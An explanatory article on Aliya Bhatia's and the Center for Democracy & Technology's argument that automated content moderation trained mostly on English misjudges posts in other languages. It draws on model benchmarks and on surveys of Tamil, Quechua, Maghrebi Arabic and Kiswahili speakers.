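# Aliya Bhatia on the limits of automated content moderation in languages other than English

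## Who Aliya Bhatia is and what she argues

Aliya Bhatia is a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties online. Since 2023 she has written, nearly always with co-authors, about content moderation in languages other than English. Content moderation means deciding which user posts a platform removes, restricts or leaves up, and most companies divide this work between people and software. Bhatia mainly criticises the software. Developers train it mostly on English text, and she argues that it therefore misjudges posts in many other languages, so platforms delete some posts that break no rules and leave up others that do.

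Bhatia's undated contributor page at Lawfare gives her present title and her subjects, which are free expression, online safety and multilingual access to the internet. An article she co-wrote in April 2026 still lists her as "policy analyst", the post she held in 2023. Before CDT she worked at Ranking Digital Rights, which studies technology companies' human rights commitments, and on widening access to the first digital census in New York State, according to a profile by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Her background, then, is in policy and campaigning, and the technical claims in her work rest mostly on computer scientists' research, which she and her co-authors interpret for people who make rules.

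### Her main texts, all written with co-authors

In May 2023, Bhatia and Gabriel Nicholas, then a research fellow at CDT, published *Lost in Translation*, which explains to a policy audience how large language models process languages other than English and where they go wrong (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023). The report covers content analysis, the use of software to infer what a text says or is about, rather than text generation. Moderation is one application, but they also worry about CV scanners and visa decisions. That September, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* published their commentary *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, where they narrowed the focus to social media and asked why nobody pays to fix the problem.

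Bhatia and Mona Elswah then surveyed and interviewed people about how platforms moderate Tamil, and CDT published their report in May 2025. In June, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared Tamil with Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua. According to the Social Science Research Council's notice of the June report, CDT divided the work over 18 months, with Elswah writing the Arabic and Kiswahili studies, Dhanaraj Thakur writing the Quechua study, and Bhatia co-writing only the Tamil study.

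*Lost in Translation* carries a notice that all its views are CDT's, so it is safest to read it as an institution's position that Bhatia helped to write. She speaks more directly for herself in interviews. She appeared with Nicholas on the podcast Techtonic, and Iyer (2025), in an article also called *Lost in Translation*, quotes her on the purpose of the Tamil study, which is to help staff inside technology companies who are already arguing for better treatment of their languages. The most recent statement of her position, also written jointly, is *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), which turns from moderation to the testing of language models generally.

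### From one classifier per harm to one model for many languages

Until about 2018, according to Nicholas and Bhatia's commentary, social media companies generally built a separate classifier for each type of harm in each language they wanted to moderate. A classifier is a program that sorts posts into categories, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". To make one, developers collect posts, pay people to label them, fit the program to some of the labelled posts and test it on the rest. A company that polices five kinds of harm in twenty languages needs a hundred classifiers, each with its own labelled posts, and a language for which nobody has paid for labels gets no classifier.

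Companies now tend to start from a language model instead. Developers train the model to predict missing words. Given "I was a bad student, I used to skip ____", it should assign a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". Training on billions of words produces a representation space, a kind of map on which stretches of text that often occur near one another lie close together. "It's so cold outside!" ends up near "I better wear a jacket". Developers then fine-tune the model, adapting it to a particular job with a small set of labelled examples. Because the model already represents a great deal of language, it can catch a hateful post whose wording matches none of those examples.

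A multilingual language model extends the idea to many languages at once, usually with English as the largest share of the text. Nicholas and Bhatia give three examples from 2023. Meta claimed that its model XLM-R could detect harmful content in 100 languages. Alphabet's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, covered 18, and the dating app Bumble screened messages in at least 15. Multilingual models appeal to companies partly because of cost, since maintaining a model for every language becomes more expensive with each language added, while a single model lets a company enter a new market with a system it already owns.

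The trend has continued. In February 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described large language models as increasingly central to the work of moderation teams, and Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, find that those teams rely on both classifiers and generative models across dozens of languages. As a result, poor coverage of a language is harder to notice than a missing classifier would be, because a multilingual model will return a score for a post in nearly any language, including those in which the score means very little.

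### The resourcedness gap

Languages differ enormously in how much text a developer can find. Nicholas and Bhatia use "resourcedness" for the volume, quality and diversity of that text, and "resourcedness gap" for the distance between English and everything else. A low-resource language is one with little good digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Their report sorts the world's languages into five bands, following a classification from 2020:

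| Band | Examples | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | English | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| High | Arabic, French, Japanese, German, Spanish, Mandarin | 6 | 2.7 billion |
| Medium | Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Slovak, Hebrew | Dozens | 2.7 billion |
| Low | Swahili, Amharic, Telugu, Burmese, Haitian Creole | Hundreds | 0.5 billion |
| Extremely low | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | Thousands | 1.1 billion |

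A medium-resource language has perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as much data as English, and low-resource languages have even less. Google's mBERT, an early multilingual model covering 104 languages, was trained on 15.5 gigabytes of English text and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba, or about 1,550 times as much English as Yoruba. Even BLOOM, whose makers set out to represent more languages, drew 30% of its training text from English and 1.2% from Indonesian.

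Much of the text that does exist in smaller languages is also poor, consisting of machine translations, gibberish, pornography or text in another language. For many low-resource languages, automatic tools mislabel the language about 95% of the time because they had so little text to learn from. Clean text tends to come from a few places, such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records, none of which reads much like the way people argue on Facebook. Wikipedia can also be misleading. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest by number of articles, but a single bot translated most of them.

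Whether a language counts as high- or low-resource depends on whether people have written it down, digitised it, labelled it and studied it, and this depends on money and power as much as on population. In the table, Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, is in the same band as Slovak. Fula has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but few datasets, and Guaraní has hardly any, although most of Paraguay's seven million people speak it. Nicholas and Bhatia trace the lead of English to the British empire and then to American technology companies. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) likewise treats historical imbalances of power as a cause of bad moderation, alongside the scarcity of data. Sometimes the cause is violence. The burning of the Jaffna Library in Sri Lanka destroyed nearly 100,000 Tamil texts, and Iyer reports Bhatia and Elswah's finding that Sri Lankan Tamil has fewer resources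 than other Tamil dialects.

Researchers also focus on English, which compounds the difference. Of 5,290 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 named English in the abstract and 27 named German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 named no language, and Nicholas and Bhatia point out that this almost always means English.

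These figures are dated, since mBERT is now many generations old. Support for individual languages can improve, and the Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* puts Hindi among the languages in which AI works well. The overall distribution of resources has changed less. CHIA (2026), a centre at the University of Cambridge, describes language-AI resources as still clustering around a small group of "winner" languages, and Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, report that 82% of internet content is in just ten languages.

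### How a model gets from English to Turkish

Given so little text, it may seem surprising that multilingual models work in smaller languages at all. They do because of cross-lingual transfer, in which a model processes one language with the help of associations from another. The commentary's illustration uses two Turkish words, *yağmur* (rain) and *şemsiye* (umbrella). Suppose the training text never brings the two together. A model with only that Turkish text to go on would have little basis for connecting them. In a multilingual model the connection can arise in stages:

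1. English text mentions rain and umbrellas together all the time, so "rain" and "umbrella" lie close together on the map.
2. Other text ties *yağmur* to "rain". Pairs of translated sentences do this directly; borrowed words, numbers and web addresses that recur across languages help to line the languages up more loosely.
3. In the same way, *şemsiye* comes to lie near "umbrella".
4. The two Turkish words therefore lie near each other, by way of the English ones.

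The last step is ordinary geometry. The straight-line distance from *yağmur* to *şemsiye* cannot be greater than the sum of the three hops from *yağmur* to "rain", from "rain" to "umbrella" and from "umbrella" to *şemsiye*, so if all three hops are short, the direct distance is short too. Real models use thousands of dimensions and shift a word's position with its context, but this description is broadly accurate.

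Because of transfer between languages, a model trained on many languages including Hindi may do better in Hindi than one trained on Hindi alone. In 2023, researchers still disagreed about why transfer works so well. Some thought the models learn concepts common to all languages, while others thought they are merely good imitators. Nicholas and Bhatia judged that any universals were limited to narrow matters such as the agreement of singular and plural verbs.

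The Turkish pair's association comes from English, which matters for moderation. This is harmless here because people in Ankara and London carry umbrellas for the same reason. But the geometry transfers associations just as well when speakers of the second language do not share them, and the map does not show which ones they share.

### The argument

This section reconstructs the argument of Bhatia and her co-authors from their joint publications, since they don't set it out as a numbered proof. "Wrongful removal" means action against a post that breaks no rule, and "missed harm" means a post that breaks the rules and stays up. "Global South" is used in CDT's sense, for the regions CDT studied in Africa, South Asia and South America.

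1. Many languages, including some with tens of millions of speakers, lack enough good text for training and testing language models.
2. Multilingual models make up the shortage with associations carried over from better-supplied languages, chiefly English.
3. Deciding whether a post breaks a rule often takes local knowledge, of slurs, dialects and political history, which those associations do not supply.
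4. Automated moderation in these languages therefore produces more wrongful removals and more missed harms, and the errors are hard for companies to detect.
5. The cost falls unequally, on the free expression and the safety of people who speak these languages, many of them in the Global South.

Bhatia argues that companies should use automated moderation systems in languages other than English only for narrow tasks, disclose where they use them, have native speakers test them, and let users appeal the results. She also argues that governments should never require these systems by law.

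The argument depends most on the third premise. Someone could accept the claims about missing text and borrowed associations and still deny that moderation suffers, if transfer carried enough local knowledge or developers found another way to supply it. This premise is also the most vulnerable to progress, since the models of 2026 are far stronger than those Nicholas and Bhatia examined. The fifth premise needs separate support because a higher error rate does not by itself show who suffers most from it. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that mistakes do more damage in some of the affected regions because social media is a main channel for news there, and that companies have little financial incentive to correct mistakes in languages whose speakers are poor.

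The conclusion also depends on whether bad automated moderation is better than none. A reader who thinks it is could accept all five premises and still want the tools deployed immediately. Nicholas and Bhatia consider this in *Lost in Translation*, where they describe two outcomes and call both "lose-lose". In one, companies deploy multilingual systems too early, and in the other they wait, offer working tools only in English and deepen the divide.

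Bhatia does not oppose automation. In *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, Givens, Ruane and Bhatia welcomed the launch, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, of a project to build shared, open-source safety software, because moderation teams need robust tools and many platforms cannot afford to build them. The 2023 commentary calls for funders to pay for the data that would improve automated moderation, and the Tamil study identifies underinvestment in automated tools as one of the things that have held moderation back. In April 2026, Bhatia and colleagues suggested that companies consider smaller models, each serving a family of similar languages. In the interview with Iyer, she advised companies about to scale up their tools to "exercise caution and consult with subject matter experts" so that the tools are rigorously tested first.

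## Why models trained mostly on English misjudge other languages

The first three premises of the argument concern scarce text, borrowed associations and missing local knowledge. Nicholas and Bhatia's *Lost in Translation* supports them by describing four limits of multilingual models: they learn from machine-translated text, they miss the context of local speakers, they work better in some languages than in others, and their faults are hard to trace. Some of the paper's examples are real events. Others, including the moderation failures in Basque and Assamese, are errors a model might make, and the paper cites no case of a platform making them.

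### Learning from translated text

Developers who lack text in a language can use machine translation. In the "translate-train" method, they translate English text into the language and fine-tune a multilingual model on the result. In the "translate-test" method, they use an English model and translate everything into English before the model analyses it. Developers also collect machine-translated text from the web by accident. Google Translate produced much of the Catalan on websites ending in .cat, including some official government sites.

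Specialists call such language "translationese". Its sentences may be simpler or more complicated than a native speaker would write. They may also repeat words, use words too rare or too common for the setting, or borrow too much or too little from the original. These errors vary by language and system, so developers struggle to filter them out, though some researchers think it can be done.

The loss of connotation probably harms moderation most. English speakers associate doves with peace, but Nicholas and Bhatia say the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an emasculating insult. A model that had learned *uso* only through translation might associate it with peace and miss a call for violence that used it. The same kind of borrowing from English connected the Turkish words for rain and umbrella, but here the borrowed association is wrong. The example is hypothetical. Nicholas and Bhatia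 give no source for the insult and name no model that has missed it, so the example explains how an error could arise but not how often one does.

Bhatia made a related point in July 2025, quoted in the Fortune article *The world's best AI models operate in English* (Hult, 2025). She said that when models meet a word they don't know, or one that doesn't exist in another culture, "they will simply make up a translation". Machine-produced datasets may therefore contain words that no native speaker uses. The article doesn't measure how common this is, but it describes a case of English associations entering Arabic through translation. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that models trained on Arabic text still referred to alcoholic drinks in Islamic religious contexts, and that much of the text had been machine-translated from English. The study examined cultural bias in Arabic models generally,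 not how they judge posts.

Moderation tools have continued to use translated data since 2023. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which are language models that label messages as safe or unsafe. Their developers report that they cover 17 and 119 languages respectively. The multilingual training data for such tools relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data.

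How much translation reduces accuracy depends on the task. *Artificially Fluent* (2025) compared a model trained on Swahili text with an English model that read the same kind of text after translation. Both sorted texts by subject, such as business or entertainment. The Swahili model classified 99.64% of items correctly and the English model 98.53%, so the English model made about four times as many errors, but still fewer than two per hundred items. However, translation probably preserves a text's subject better than it preserves an insult.

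### Slurs that depend on local history

Assamese has about fifteen million speakers, mostly in northeast India. In many languages "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a neutral description, but in Assam it is a coded slur, because it casts Assamese Muslims as foreigners at a time when the Indian government has pursued repatriation. Nicholas and Bhatia take this from a 2019 report by the campaign group Avaaz. They ask the reader to imagine a multilingual model fine-tuned to find anti-Muslim posts in Assamese, and argue that it would probably miss the phrase without extensive native text or an expert's help. The misleading association in their example would likely come from Bengali, a related language. The problem is therefore wider than the dominance of English, since a model could pick up the wrong connotation from any related language with more text.

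The 2023 examples of real errors of context come from other kinds of software. Around 2020, Google Translate added gender to genderless Hungarian sentences. In their commentary, Nicholas and Bhatia describe a classifier trained on only a few examples of an Arabic dialect. It misclassified words like "gay" and "lesbian", which led to mass takedowns of posts by and for LGBTQ+ people. They say this classifier was not built on a language model. The most direct evidence in the 2023 report is a 2022 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that multilingual models did no better than random guessing at detecting hate speech in some languages.

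Models can misjudge dialects of English too. According to the research that Sabadin and colleagues review, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. No language has more text than English, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. The people who labelled the tweets were part of the problem. When researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive. This supports the third premise, that judging a post takes knowledge of who is speaking and how. It also weakens the link to the first premise, because more text would not by itself correct labels written by people who misread the dialect.

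### Whether models "cannot" work equally well

Nicholas and Bhatia's strongest technical claim is that multilingual models "do not and cannot work equally well in all languages". They attribute this to the curse of multilinguality, in which a model of fixed size gets worse at individual languages as developers train it on more of them. A model stores what it learns in a limited number of adjustable values, called parameters, and the languages compete for them.

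The curse of multilinguality, in which languages compete for a model's limited capacity, does not by itself explain why models do worse in small languages. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the competition harms high-resource languages, while low-resource languages benefit from transfer. That would narrow the gap. The explanation also needs an assumption about how developers divide the capacity, and Nicholas and Bhatia provide one when they argue that companies have reasons to favour the languages of richer users. They add that a language fares better if it resembles a high-resource one. In one test, Google's mBERT worked better in Swiss German, which is close to German, than in Estonian, and better in Estonian than in Uyghur, which has no high-resource relative and uses four alphabets.

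Languages also share limited room in a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments from which it builds text. A longer list makes training more expensive, so developers keep it short, often by splitting words, so "tasks" might become "ta" and "sks". The most frequent pieces in the training text usually make the list, so mostly English text produces a mostly English vocabulary. A model might have an entry for "riposte" but none for *escritorio*, the ordinary Spanish word for desk, and might lack an entire letter of Tigrinya. Poor coverage makes the model worse at representing how words relate. It also makes a classifier more likely to miss an abusive message that contains typing errors, altered spacing or an added friendly word such as "love".

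Later experiments put numbers on the competition for parameters. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

L = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L is the model's prediction error in a given language, K the number of training languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. The second term, the curse of multilinguality, grows slowly with the number of languages and shrinks as the model gets larger. The third term falls slightly as languages are added, because transfer between languages reduces the amount of text needed in each. To cover four times as many languages without increasing the error, a developer needs a model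 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. Training then takes a little under four times as much computation.

Other results point the same way:

- Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, went from 25 to 400 languages in a model of 3 billion parameters while holding the amount of English constant. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the error in English was 2.678 at both ends. It rose from 2.675 to 2.707 when the researchers gave small languages extra weight, and they blame noisy text for the general decline under that regime.
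- In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which studied a later stage of training, adding languages generally helped or did no harm, and low-resource languages gained most. The only clear decline came in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on one of two tasks.
- *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's map of language need grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, though the curse still appears in practice.

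"Cannot" is therefore too strong if it means that no larger model could overcome the limit. But the formula includes the amount of training data (D) as well as the number of parameters (N), and developers can't obtain more Swahili text as easily as they can add parameters. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, progress in Hindi and Swahili slowed as the models were trained repeatedly on the same limited text. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every partner language considered, and transfer was markedly weaker between languages with different scripts. Larger models weaken the argument that languages compete for capacity, but they do little to change the first premise, the shortage of good text.

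### Recent test scores

A system that is less accurate in Tamil than in English may still be accurate enough for a platform to use in Tamil, so the gap alone does not show that it is inadequate. The 2023 evidence also came mainly from mBERT and XLM-R, which newer models outperform.

The best recent result for Tamil counts against Bhatia. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on short hateful and harmless statements in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged statements that are hateful with the share of hateful statements that are flagged; 100 is perfect. The table gives scores before any extra training. The tests include no standard English, so the nearest comparison is Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English.

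| Model | Singlish | Mandarin | Tamil | Tagalog | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 79.9 | 74.8 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek | 77.0 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen | 73.5 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 8B | 73.9 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 65.1 |

OpenAI's o3, since superseded, did better in Tamil than in Singlish or Mandarin. Llama and Qwen, further down the table, fit the pattern Bhatia would predict, scoring about 15 points lower in Tamil than in Singlish. A company that must score every post has a reason to prefer a small, cheap model, so the choice of model may matter more to Tamil speakers than what the best one can do. Extra training on up to 5,000 labelled social media posts per language raised Qwen's Tamil score from 58.3 to 70.1 but lowered its Mandarin score from 73.1 to 62.3.

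Translators adapted the test cases from 655 English templates, with help from language models for most of the newer languages, and native speakers checked the results. Local experts chose the protected groups and, for the newer languages, common slurs. The researchers kept only high-quality cases and did not set out to test the mixing of languages, which is common in real posts, so the scores may overstate how well the models perform on such posts. Even so, the models did worst on tests built on slang, and they often mistook counter-speech, which quotes hate in order to condemn it, for hate.

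In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), the best results on tweets were modestly lower in Urdu than in English. The top F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.87 in English, 0.85 in Spanish and 0.81 in Urdu. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the English and Spanish scores, and Qwen 2.5 produced the Urdu score.

Tests of dedicated moderation tools support Bhatia's argument. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems, including PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, on test cases written or validated by native speakers of eleven languages. They tested whether each system could distinguish implicit hate, which contains no slurs or explicit insults, from harmless statements that look hateful, such as counter-speech. The ranking score below is the probability that a system rates a random hateful case above a random harmless one, so guessing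 would score 0.5. The annotators' figure is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native annotators | PolyGuard: harmless cases flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 63.5% | 4.3% |
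| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Larger models did much better than smaller ones in nine languages but hardly any better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between languages widened as the models improved. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that general progress will help the worst-served languages. It also doesn't fit a simple version of Bhatia's account. Nicholas and Bhatia class Arabic as high-resource, alongside Spanish, yet the guard models did far better in Polish, which is not in that group. The amount of text in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well a moderation tool will work in it.

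PolyGuard flagged more than half of the harmless cases in every language, including English. Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that Arabic had the highest rate, but by their own statistical test, the differences between languages are no larger than chance would produce. The differences in missed hate are much larger than chance would produce. On this evidence, speakers of badly served languages get less protection from hate, but excessive flagging affects speakers of every language.

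The study has several limitations. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, the statements are artificial, and the guard models are meant to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The researchers are two founders and an adviser of a company that develops the kind of system they favour. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether a much larger general model would do as well in Arabic as o3 did in Tamil.

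### Faults that are hard to trace

The Italian example is the only one of the three moderation failures that actually happened. *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2* (Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan, 2020) describes Google's entry in an Italian language-technology competition. Nicholas and Bhatia report that the model flagged tweets containing *sfiga*, roughly "bad luck", as hate speech. Only three training examples contained that string of letters, and two were labelled "hateful", since *sfigati* is an insult meaning "losers". Nicholas and Bhatia attribute the error to the model behind Perspective API, but the competition paper's abstract says only that the team based its entry in part on Perspective's technology, so the case does not show that the public service made the same mistake.

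Google's researchers did find the cause. They had a small set of labelled Italian examples to search, and the error did not depend on transfer between languages. Nicholas and Bhatia then imagine a multilingual model that carries the Italian association over to the Turkish word *şanssız*, "unlucky", and begins flagging Turkish posts. An engineer could search the Turkish examples and find nothing wrong, because the fault would lie in Italian data and in an undocumented link between the languages. The example is hypothetical, but it is a plausible account of why such faults would be hard to repair.

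Models' errors in other languages can go unnoticed because developers often test them with benchmarks translated from English, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4 in 26 languages in 2023. A translated test measures how a model handles translated language, and may contain no local slurs. Paying local people to write tests instead is expensive, and they sometimes need to be experts in politics as well as language. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that for Bosnia and Herzegovina, a company would need people who know several languages and understand several ethnic conflicts without taking sides.

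The tests must also be large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and a company tested 100 cases in each, the best and worst languages would still differ by about 9 points by chance. Detecting that one language's error rate is 10 points higher than the others' takes around 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point gap takes around 800. A company needs that many cases for each kind of error, flagging harmless statements and missing hateful ones, because either error rate can mislead on its own. One system they tested, a list of offensive words, flagged none of the harmless statements in romanised Hindi, the best result in any language. But it also missed all of the implicit hate, because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script and matched nothing.

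## Wrongful removals and missed abuse in Tamil and three other languages

Bhatia's fourth premise is that automated moderation in poorly served languages produces both more wrongful removals and more missed harms. Her main evidence is CDT's studies of four languages. Tamil speakers told CDT that platforms removed too many of their posts and left too much abuse in place. These complaints can sound contradictory, since a stricter platform should miss less abuse.

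### How both errors can rise together

A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts, and raising it does the reverse. A classifier that is worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones can both miss more abuse and wrongly flag more harmless posts. Suppose people publish 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break the rules. One classifier catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Another catches 60% and wrongly flags 3%.

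| | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| Harmless posts as a share of all flagged posts | 52% | 83% |

Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on harmless posts produces many errors. The better classifier still flags more harmless posts than harmful ones.

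If software wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts at random, someone who writes 50 of them has about a 40% chance of having at least one flagged, and someone who writes 90 has about a 60% chance. A survey that asks people whether they have ever lost a post therefore partly measures how much they post.

### What Tamil speakers reported

Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, drew on an online survey of 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka, 17 interviews and a roundtable with 10 computer scientists. The interviewees included moderators, company policy staff, digital rights advocates and Tamil content creators. The survey ran in English and Tamil in November and December 2024 and paid respondents US$10. It was circulated by CDT's partner in Bangalore, the Centre for Internet & Society, and by interviewees who had belonged to Tamil online communities,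 and was also shared on a Tamil Reddit forum. These channels probably favoured people already active online and interested in digital rights. Because 138 of the 147 respondents were from India, Bhatia and Elswah tried to compensate by interviewing Sri Lankan Tamils. The percentages therefore mostly describe Indian users, while the accounts of the Sri Lankan civil war come from interviews.

About 57% of respondents said a platform had removed their content at least once. About 82% were worried about hate speech and 81% about misleading content. Of the 110 who had reported a post to a platform, 69 (63%) were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the response, and 25 were satisfied. Dissatisfaction only roughly indicates how much harm platforms missed, because some of the reported posts may not have broken any rules.

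Many interviewees said platforms had removed archival material from Sri Lanka's civil war, especially if it referred to the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), the separatist group that the state defeated in 2009. Some governments and platforms classify the LTTE as a terrorist organisation. One academic lost posts of newspaper clippings from the 1980s. One interviewee said platforms also took down photographs of shopfronts bearing the name Prabhakaran, which is common among Tamils and was also the LTTE leader's name. Several mentioned the removal of the Facebook and Instagram accounts of *Tamil Guardian*, a news site that had reported on the group.

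Most complaints about missed abuse concern caste. A Tamil journalist in India said that platforms sometimes removed misogynist slurs but never caste slurs in Tamil. The journalist also reported death threats they had received in Tamil, and the platform replied that it found no violation. When the journalist posted screenshots of the abuse, the platform removed the screenshots and left the original messages up. The models that Ng and colleagues tested often made a similar mistake with counter-speech. Companies could have used a list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil, that the Indian group Tattle publishes for moderation teams.

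### Four languages compared

Elswah and colleagues combined the Tamil survey with three others, for a total of 562 respondents in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025.

| Language | Speakers (approx.) | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech | A leading explanation for removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 80 million | 57.8% | 82% | To silence the user's opinion |
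| Quechua | 10 million | 42.2% | 77% | Political reasons |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | 41.4% | 77% | Political reasons |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | 22.4% | 76% | The post broke the rules |

CDT classes all four languages as low-resource, yet Tamil speakers reported removals more than twice as often as Kiswahili speakers. Scarcity of text alone cannot explain a difference that large. Worry about hate speech, however, hardly varies among the four groups. If bad classifiers were causing both wrongful removals and missed abuse, the groups that lose the most posts should also be clearly more worried about abuse, but Tamil speakers are only slightly more worried than the rest.

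The Quechua figure is especially hard to interpret because some of the people surveyed post in Spanish or in both languages, so an unknown share of the removed posts may have been in Spanish. Interviewees said that platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated, and former moderators recalled harmful posts staying up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent in the rules. The main problem in Quechua may therefore be harmful posts that stay up, and the survey's removal figure may reflect moderation of Spanish more than of Quechua.

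The samples also differ in ways that could affect the ranking. Wanjiru (2024) used *Participate in Our Kiswahili Content Moderation Study* to invite members of a Kenyan technology policy mailing list to take the survey and share it, especially in Tanzania. Nobody knows whether people recruited that way post as much, or as politically, as members of a Tamil forum. The North African survey took place during the war in Gaza, and *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that most participants said the war had brought the heaviest censorship they had experienced. A Moroccan influencer said that Instagram stories mentioning Palestine drew barely 1,000 views instead of the usual 20,000. These percentages can't be turned into error rates without knowing how much each group posted, and about what.

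### What users believe about removals

All of these surveys record what users think happened to them. Bhatia and Elswah asked the Tamil speakers who had lost posts why they thought the platform had acted, and 83 answered:

| Explanation | Respondents |
|---|---|
| To silence my opinion | 55 |
| I violated the community standards | 12 |
| For political reasons | 11 |
| They are biased against us | 3 |
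| They don't understand my language | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

Only one person in 83 gave the explanation one would expect from Bhatia's argument. But users can't see how a platform reached its decision, and a classifier that mistakes a newspaper clipping for propaganda looks to them exactly like censorship. The survey therefore neither refutes Bhatia nor provides evidence that language was the problem. One interviewee, a Tamil computing expert and former moderator, said, "It's not the language, it's the bias." He said that posts criticising the government were treated the same way in Tamil and in English.

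Most people whose posts are removed think the platform was wrong, whatever language they use. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, cite a survey of 907 users of Reddit, a mainly English-language site, whose posts had been removed. Only 18% considered the removal appropriate. Among the Tamil speakers, 12 of 83 (14%) said they had broken the rules. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think Tamil speakers reject removals unusually often.

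### Governments and banned organisations

Some of the removals that Tamil speakers described may have resulted from government requests or national law rather than a misreading of Tamil. Current and former company staff told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms often comply with government removal requests and give users little notice. Companies also write national law into their own rules. The head of policy at an Indian social media company said its standards were "largely a subset" of Indian law, including a ban on insulting the national flag. A better Tamil classifier would not restore posts that a company removed at a government's request, and might help the company find more like them.

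It is hard to know how often governments ask platforms to remove posts. Some platforms publish how many legal requests they receive from each country, but the Middle East Institute points out that governments can also ask for removals in other ways. A Sri Lankan Tamil journalist said a platform had removed a friend's photograph of people holding gloriosa lilies, which had a caption about remembrance and resistance. Nobody told the friend whether the platform had acted on its own or at a government's request.

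The lily also complicates the claim that platforms lack local knowledge. It is a symbol of the Tamil nationalist movement, and people associate it with the LTTE. If the flower was the reason for the removal, then somebody, or some program, recognized the symbol. The fault would then lie in a rule that treats mourning as support for a banned group, or in a decision that failed to distinguish the two. The shopfronts fit Bhatia's account better, since anyone familiar with Tamil names would know that most people called Prabhakaran have no connection with the war. But both cases involve photographs, so the failures of text models that Nicholas and Bhatia described in 2023 may have played no part.

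### Global and local approaches

In CDT's terms, a "global approach" applies one set of rules to all users, and a "local approach" adapts rules and staffing to a language or region. Elswah and colleagues place Meta, X and YouTube in the first group and TikTok, Reddit, Quora and the Indian company ShareChat in the second. A former policy lead at a US company described its practice as a "coverage model", in which staff asked mostly during crises whether they had enough resources for a language.

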